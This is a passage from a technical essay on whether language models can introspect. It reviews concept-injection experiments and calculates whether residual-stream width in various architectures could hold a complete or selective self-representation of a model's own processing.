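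In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers found that 32 of the 1,024 attention heads influence whether the model reports a change, and that a single head in layer 17 largely determines which token it names. They then set the outputs of the 32 heads to what they would have been with an injection at one token, and the output of the single head to what it would have been with an injection at another. The model named the second token in 38 per cent of trials and the first in 3 per cent.

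Macar and colleagues, by contrast, found no individual head that mattered much, probably because the tasks differ. In Zou and colleagues' test, the injection affects one earlier token, so attention has to carry the information to the position where the model answers.

Zou and colleagues also found that the size of a change matters less than how well the model reads it. In Llama, the concepts that the model located most accurately changed the keys only 8 per cent more than other concepts did, but the queries of the 32 heads responded to these changes 20 per cent more strongly.

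The dispute is partly about what counts as introspection, and there is less disagreement about how much information the models report. The circuits found so far detect narrow facts, such as whether or where something changed. A circuit like this could work perfectly while conveying almost nothing about the billions of other activations.

### Larger and more capable models

Opus 4 and 4.1 did best in Lindsey's experiments, but performance among the other Claude models didn't closely follow their general ability. Training had a large effect. None of the base models, which aren't trained as assistants, did better than chance. Macar and colleagues found the same for the base version of Gemma 3 27B, which reported an injection in about 40 per cent of trials whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, for which the developers released a copy from each stage of training, the ability to detect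 injections appeared only after training on pairs of better and worse answers.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues repeated their tests on two larger models. The accuracies are for the main framing, where guessing gives 50 per cent. The last column shows the accuracy with the best of the 24 prompts.

| Model | Accuracy without a document | Accuracy with the document on information flow | Most information about the concept (bits) |
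|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 50% | 70% | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 38% | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 55% | 89% | 1.19 |

Reports from both larger models contained less information about the concept than the 32B model's, although the researchers ran fewer repetitions on them. The document that helped the Qwen models led Llama to report an injection in 97 per cent of trials that had none. Singh and colleagues had found that Qwen2.5 72B almost never reports injections, but that result may depend on the prompt.

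Size doesn't predict the results across model families either. In Lederman and Mahowald's tests, Qwen3-235B detected up to 54 per cent of injections, compared with 32 per cent for the larger Llama 3.1 405B. In Zou and colleagues' location test, averaged over all label formats, Qwen3 4B scored 54 per cent, Llama 3.1 8B 44 per cent and Gemma 3 12B 66 per cent. Macar and colleagues found higher detection rates in Qwen3-235B than in the smaller Gemma 3 27B, but these models also come from different developers.

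Li and colleagues compared models within the same family, which is a better test of the effect of size. In both the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 series, larger models generally had more control over the direction for morality. But the estimated number of controllable dimensions didn't grow, and was again between 32 and 128 in Llama 3.1 70B, whose residual vectors are twice as wide as those of the 8B model. The method could have missed even a threefold increase, because they tested no components between 32 and 128.

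## Does scaling put a complete self-representation further out of reach?

Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in its series, has residual vectors four times as wide as those of the 8B model, and both models accept up to 131,072 tokens. At that length, the activations of the 405B model would fill almost four times as many of its own residual vectors as those of the 8B model would. But specifying the text, from which anyone with the weights can recompute the activations, takes only a quarter as many. Scaling therefore affects two ratios, which can move in opposite directions:

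raw ratio = N(T) / d

information ratio = T · log₂ V / (16 · d)

N(T) is the raw count of activations for T tokens. Each ratio is the number of residual vectors needed, so one vector is enough only if the ratio is 1 or less.

### Why width doesn't lower the raw ratio

Dividing the formula for N(T) by the width gives

N(T)/d = L·T·(1 + (H·dₖ + 2·G·dₖ + m)/d) + L·H·T(T + 1)/(2·d)

The 1 in the bracket stands for the residual vectors themselves. There are L·T of them, so the ratio is always greater than L·T. Widening the model doesn't lower this bound, because each vector gets wider too. The rest of the bracket changes little with size, since designers usually widen the MLPs along with the stream. The whole bracket comes to 8 in GPT-2 and GPT-3, 6 in Llama 3.1 8B and 5.4 in Llama 3.1 405B.

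The last term counts attention weights. Designers have usually widened models by adding heads, while each head kept a size of 64 or 128 numbers. If H·dₖ equals d, the term becomes

L·T(T + 1) / (2·dₖ)

and the width cancels out. Doubling the depth doubles this term, and doubling the context roughly quadruples it.

### Context has outgrown width

The information ratio doesn't depend on depth, because extra layers process the same text. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 160,000 entries carries 16 or 17 bits, and each number in the vector has 16 bits, so the vector needs about one number per token to hold the context. The ratio is therefore close to T/d, the number of tokens in the context divided by the width of the vector.

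| Model | Layers | Width | Context | Residual vectors (L·T) | Attention weights and index scores, in residual vectors | Information ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 1,600 | 1,024 | 49,152 | 394,000 | 0.62 |
| GPT-3 | 96 | 12,288 | 2,048 | 196,608 | 1.6 million | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 4,096 | 131,072 | 4.2 million | 2.1 billion | 34 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,384 | 131,072 | 16.5 million | 8.5 billion | 8.5 |
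| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 40 | 4 × 5,120 | 1,048,576 | 41.9 million | 2.3 billion | 54 |
| Tencent Hy4 | 78 | 4 × 6,144 | 1,048,576 | 81.8 million | over 1.1 billion | 45 |

The last two rows use the configurations in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) and Tencent's *Hy4 preview*. Both models have four parallel residual streams, which the table treats as one vector. They also use sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some earlier tokens, and the model computes the index scores to select them. The figure for GPT-3 assumes that every layer attends to all earlier tokens, although alternate layers used a sparser pattern.

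In GPT-2 XL and GPT-3, a single residual stream vector had enough bits to encode any prompt the model could accept. GPT-3's longest prompt would have taken only a sixth of those bits. From GPT-2 XL to GPT-3, width grew almost eightfold while context length only doubled. Since then, context length has grown 512-fold, but the four streams of Hy4 together are only twice as wide as GPT-3's single stream.

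The number of weights a wider residual stream needs explains much of this. An ordinary layer of width d has about 12·d² weights, so doubling the width quadruples the number of weights. The residual vector of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would need 1.1 million numbers for the model's information ratio to fall to 1 at full context, and 40 ordinary layers of that width would have about 600 trillion weights. A longer context needs no extra weights, and DeepSeek-AI calculates that going from 4,000 to a million tokens increases the arithmetic per generated token by only a quarter.

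The ratios for the older models are low only if the reader uses every bit of the number format. At the 1.2 bits per dimension that Kuratov and colleagues measured in Llama 3.1 8B, all the ratios would be about 13 times as high, and GPT-3's would be 2.2. Predictable text lowers the ratios. If English takes half a bit per character, one vector of Llama 3.1 405B can hold about 133,000 tokens, slightly more than the model's context. The four streams of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash could hold about 166,000 tokens, a sixth of that model's context.

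Images raise the information ratio. An image at DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's maximum resolution, about 1,344 by 1,344 pixels, takes up only 1,024 positions but has 43 million bits uncompressed, more than twice as many as a million arbitrary tokens. Even if lossless compression halved its size, specifying the image would take as many bits as 66 residual vectors hold, counting all four streams in each.

### Several residual streams

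The four streams in the DeepSeek and Tencent models come from a design called hyper-connections. The residual state at one position is a table X with n rows, one for each stream, and d columns. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) gives the update at each layer as

new X = B·X + C·F(A·X)

Here F is the layer, which still works on a single vector of width d. A mixes the n streams into that vector, C distributes the layer's output over the streams, and B mixes the streams with one another.

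Using four residual streams instead of one makes the vector in the comparison four times as wide. This lowers the information ratio from 217 to 54 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and from 180 to 45 for Hy4. In the raw ratio, the L·T term stays the same because every residual state widens by the same factor. The number of queries, MLP activations and attention weights doesn't grow with the number of streams, so their part of the raw ratio falls to a quarter.

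Adding streams takes much less computation than widening layers. Raschka's *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures* describes an early experiment in which hyper-connections raised the arithmetic per token of a model with seven billion weights from 13.36 to only 13.38 billion operations. DeepSeek's version, with four streams, lengthened the training of a 27-billion-weight model by 6.7 per cent. Judged only by how many numbers they hold, about 220 streams of 5,120 numbers would be enough for any text of a million tokens, though moving that much data through memory would be slow.

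However, no layer reads all four streams at full width. Each layer of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash receives one mixture of 5,120 numbers, and DeepSeek-V4, according to Raschka, also combines the streams into a single vector before the final normalization. Different layers can read different mixtures, so the model can use the extra space over several steps. The ratios of 217 and 180 are more relevant to what a single step can take in.

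The streams may also hold overlapping information. DeepSeek-AI requires the entries of B to be non-negative and each row and column to sum to 1, so that repeated mixing doesn't amplify the signal. The mixing step therefore replaces each stream with a weighted average of all four. Repeated averaging can make the streams more alike, in which case they would carry less information than four separate vectors could.

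### Layers that read earlier outputs directly

*Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026) describes the ordinary residual vector as "a single compressed state that conflates all earlier layer outputs". Once an output is part of the sum, deeper layers can't retrieve it separately. The team's alternative keeps the outputs apart and gives layer ℓ a weighted sum of them:

input to layer ℓ = α₀·v₀ + α₁·v₁ + … + αₗ₋₁·vₗ₋₁

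Here v₀ is the token's embedding, and the other vectors are the outputs of earlier layers at the same position, counting attention and MLPs as separate layers. The model computes the weights by comparing a learned vector for layer ℓ with each output and applying softmax.

In the full version of the comparison, a deeper model has more activations but also keeps more vectors at each position. If the comparison covers only layer outputs, depth cancels out. The state at the last position contains all of that position's layer outputs, so the ratio of all layer outputs to those in the state is about T, the number of positions.

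Keeping every output takes a lot of memory. A simple implementation triples the activations that the software must save during training, according to *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026). The Kimi Team therefore also offers a block version, which sums the outputs within each group of layers and keeps only one vector per group. About eight groups preserve most of the benefit. In the team's experiments, the block version predicted text as well as a standard model trained with 1.25 times as much computation.

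Kimi K3 divides its 93 layers into eight groups. The group outputs and the embedding make nine vectors per position, which lowers the information ratio at full context from 158 to about 18. As with hyper-connections, each layer still receives only one vector of width d. The retained outputs come only from the layer's own position, so information about processing at other positions still has to arrive through attention.

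### Sparse attention and sliding windows

Most other recent design changes reduce what the model computes or stores for each token. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each attention head attends to at most 512 selected entries and the 128 most recent tokens, so the model computes fewer than 1.6 million attention weights per token, however long the text is. With ordinary attention, it would compute 2.7 billion for the last token of a full context.

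That would remove the T² from the raw ratio if the model didn't have to find the 512 entries first. An indexer with 32 small heads finds them, and in four layers it scores every earlier entry. At the end of a full context, this takes about 86 million scores for one token. Index scores make up more than 95 per cent of the 2.3 billion in the table, and they still grow with the square of the context length. Ordinary attention with the same heads would have given 69 billion, so sparse attention makes the full state much smaller without changing how it grows.

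The figure for Hy4, which selects 2,048 tokens at a time, assumes that only one layer runs an indexer and the others reuse its selection. Each additional indexing layer would add 0.7 billion to the figure.

Sliding windows have a similar effect. In the base model from Marin, an open research project, 36 of the 48 layers attend to only the last 2,048 tokens, according to Raschka's gallery. At the model's full context of 262,144 tokens, this cuts the number of attention weights to about 26 per cent of what full attention would require. Nearly all the remaining weights are in the 12 layers that attend to the whole text, where the number of weights still grows quadratically with the text's length.

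Kimi lists 69 of Kimi K3's 93 layers as using Kimi Delta Attention, which has no attention weights and no growing cache. Each head keeps a fixed-size table of numbers and updates it with every token. SemiAnalysis gives 96 heads of size 128 per layer, so the tables of all 69 layers would hold 108 million numbers. At 16 bits each, that is almost 100 times the number of bits needed to specify a million arbitrary tokens. A fixed-size memory can therefore be large enough to hold the text, even though a single residual vector is far too small. The other 24 layers still use a growing cache.

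### Smaller caches and what they leave unread

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also shares its cache between layers. Only four of the 40 layers produce their own long-range keys and values, and three of these store one entry for every two tokens. The long-range cache therefore grows by 1,600 numbers per token, compared with 65,536 in Llama 3.1 8B.

The residual states don't shrink in the same way. If a token passes through all 40 layers, their outputs contain 819,200 numbers, or 512 for every number in the long-range cache. In Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio is two to one. Cache compression leaves the width unchanged and makes the full state only slightly smaller, but it lets later positions read much less of the earlier processing.

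Sharing keys and values also determines which layers' outputs later positions can attend to. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the long-range keys and values for the top 20 layers all come from the output of layer 20. Computation in layers 21 to 40 can therefore affect later positions only through the 128-token sliding window or the chosen token. Raschka explains that in Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, only the first 15 of 35 layers compute keys and values, which the last 20 reuse. This saves 2.7 gigabytes of memory at a context of 128,000 tokens, but the outputs of layers 15 to 35 never enter the cache. If researchers injected a concept only into those layers while the model processed a fixed text, the injection couldn't affect the model's later output.

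For long prompts, the full state of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is smaller. The upper layers' long-range keys and values come from layer 20, so most prompt tokens don't need to be processed by the layers above it. The software runs the top 20 layers only on the last 128 tokens of the prompt and on the tokens the model generates.

DeepSeek-V4 instead compresses along the text. Some of its layers merge the keys and values of every four tokens into one entry, and others merge those of every 128. Each entry has 512 numbers in a mix of 8-bit and 16-bit formats, for a total of 4,608 bits. Specifying 128 arbitrary tokens takes about 2,200 bits, so even an entry that covers 128 tokens has room for their exact text. But the merging is a weighted average learned for prediction, and it may well lose the wording.

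These systems also change how closely the text determines the activations. *DeepSeek-V4* describes software that adds numbers in the same order whatever else the GPU is processing, so other users' requests no longer affect the rounding. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* introduces a new source of variation, which arises when a user continues a stored conversation and the software has to rebuild the missing keys and values of the sliding windows. Rebuilding them exactly would require rerunning 128 tokens for each layer, but the software reruns only the last 128 tokens in total. The activations then depend slightly on where the stored text ended, so a complete self-representation would have to record that position too, using up to 20 bits each time.

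DeepSeek-AI found that this shortcut barely affected answer quality. This suggests the model makes little use of information relayed from one window to the next, or can get the same information from its long-range cache.

### Repeated layers

Running layers more than once raises the raw ratio but leaves the information ratio unchanged. When GLM-5.4 runs its middle layers a second time, they reuse the long-range keys and values selected on the first pass, so the extra processing adds no new ones. Raschka estimates the growing part of the cache at 93 kibibytes per token, the same as for a GLM model from June 2026 that runs 78 layers once.

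In Inkling 2 Mini, 12 of the 24 layers run three times and the other 12 run once, which gives 48 layer runs per token. Its cache takes 192 kibibytes per token, or 4 kibibytes per layer run, so it probably stores separate keys and values for each run.

Repeating layers in a loop may still help the model use the information in its vectors. Models with more layers usually recovered more of the text packed into a vector, and a loop adds processing steps without adding weights.

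### Selective self-models

A model could keep a selective self-model instead of a complete self-representation, recording only certain facts about its processing, such as which paragraph an answer relied on or whether two pieces of evidence disagreed. If the list of facts stays the same, scaling makes this easier. A 1,000-bit record would take up 1.5 per cent of the bits used to store one residual vector in Llama 3.1 8B, and 0.4 per cent in the 405B model.

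Larger models may also store more information per dimension. In the cramming experiments, Llama 3.1 8B carried slightly more bits per dimension than the smaller Llama models. If the 405B model only matched the 8B model's rate, one vector would carry about 19,500 bits, four times as many as in the 8B model.

But a larger model also has more to describe. Suppose the self-model lists, for every attention head, the earlier token that received the most weight. There are L·H heads, and naming one of T tokens takes log₂ T bits. If H·dₖ equals d, the list takes up this share of the vector:

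L·H·log₂ T / (16·d) = L·log₂ T / (16·dₖ)

Width cancels out again. At the end of a full context, the list would take up 27 per cent of a residual vector in Llama 3.1 8B and 105 per cent in Llama 3.1 405B, so it would not fit in the larger model's vector even though that vector is four times as wide. The problem grows slowly because depth has increased much less than context. GPT-2 XL already had 48 layers, and Hy4 has 78.

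Sharing between layers can make such a record shorter. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 38 layers attend to selected entries, but only eight make their own selection, and the rest reuse one of those. Listing 512 entries out of about a million takes roughly 6,400 bits. All eight selections would take about 49,000 bits, or 15 per cent of the four streams. If each of the 38 layers made its own selection, the lists would take 71 per cent.

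How much a larger model has to describe also depends on what it is asked. Naming one paragraph out of 1,000 takes ten bits in a model of any size. An account of how each component contributed to that choice gets longer as the number of components grows, unless many of them do the same job and can share one entry. The number of heads and layers doesn't show how many different jobs there are.

The self-report experiments give little sign that models use extra width to represent their own computation, since larger models did not consistently do better. Those experiments required only a few bits, so the limit on selective self-models is more likely to be what a model has learned to read and report than the width of its vectors.
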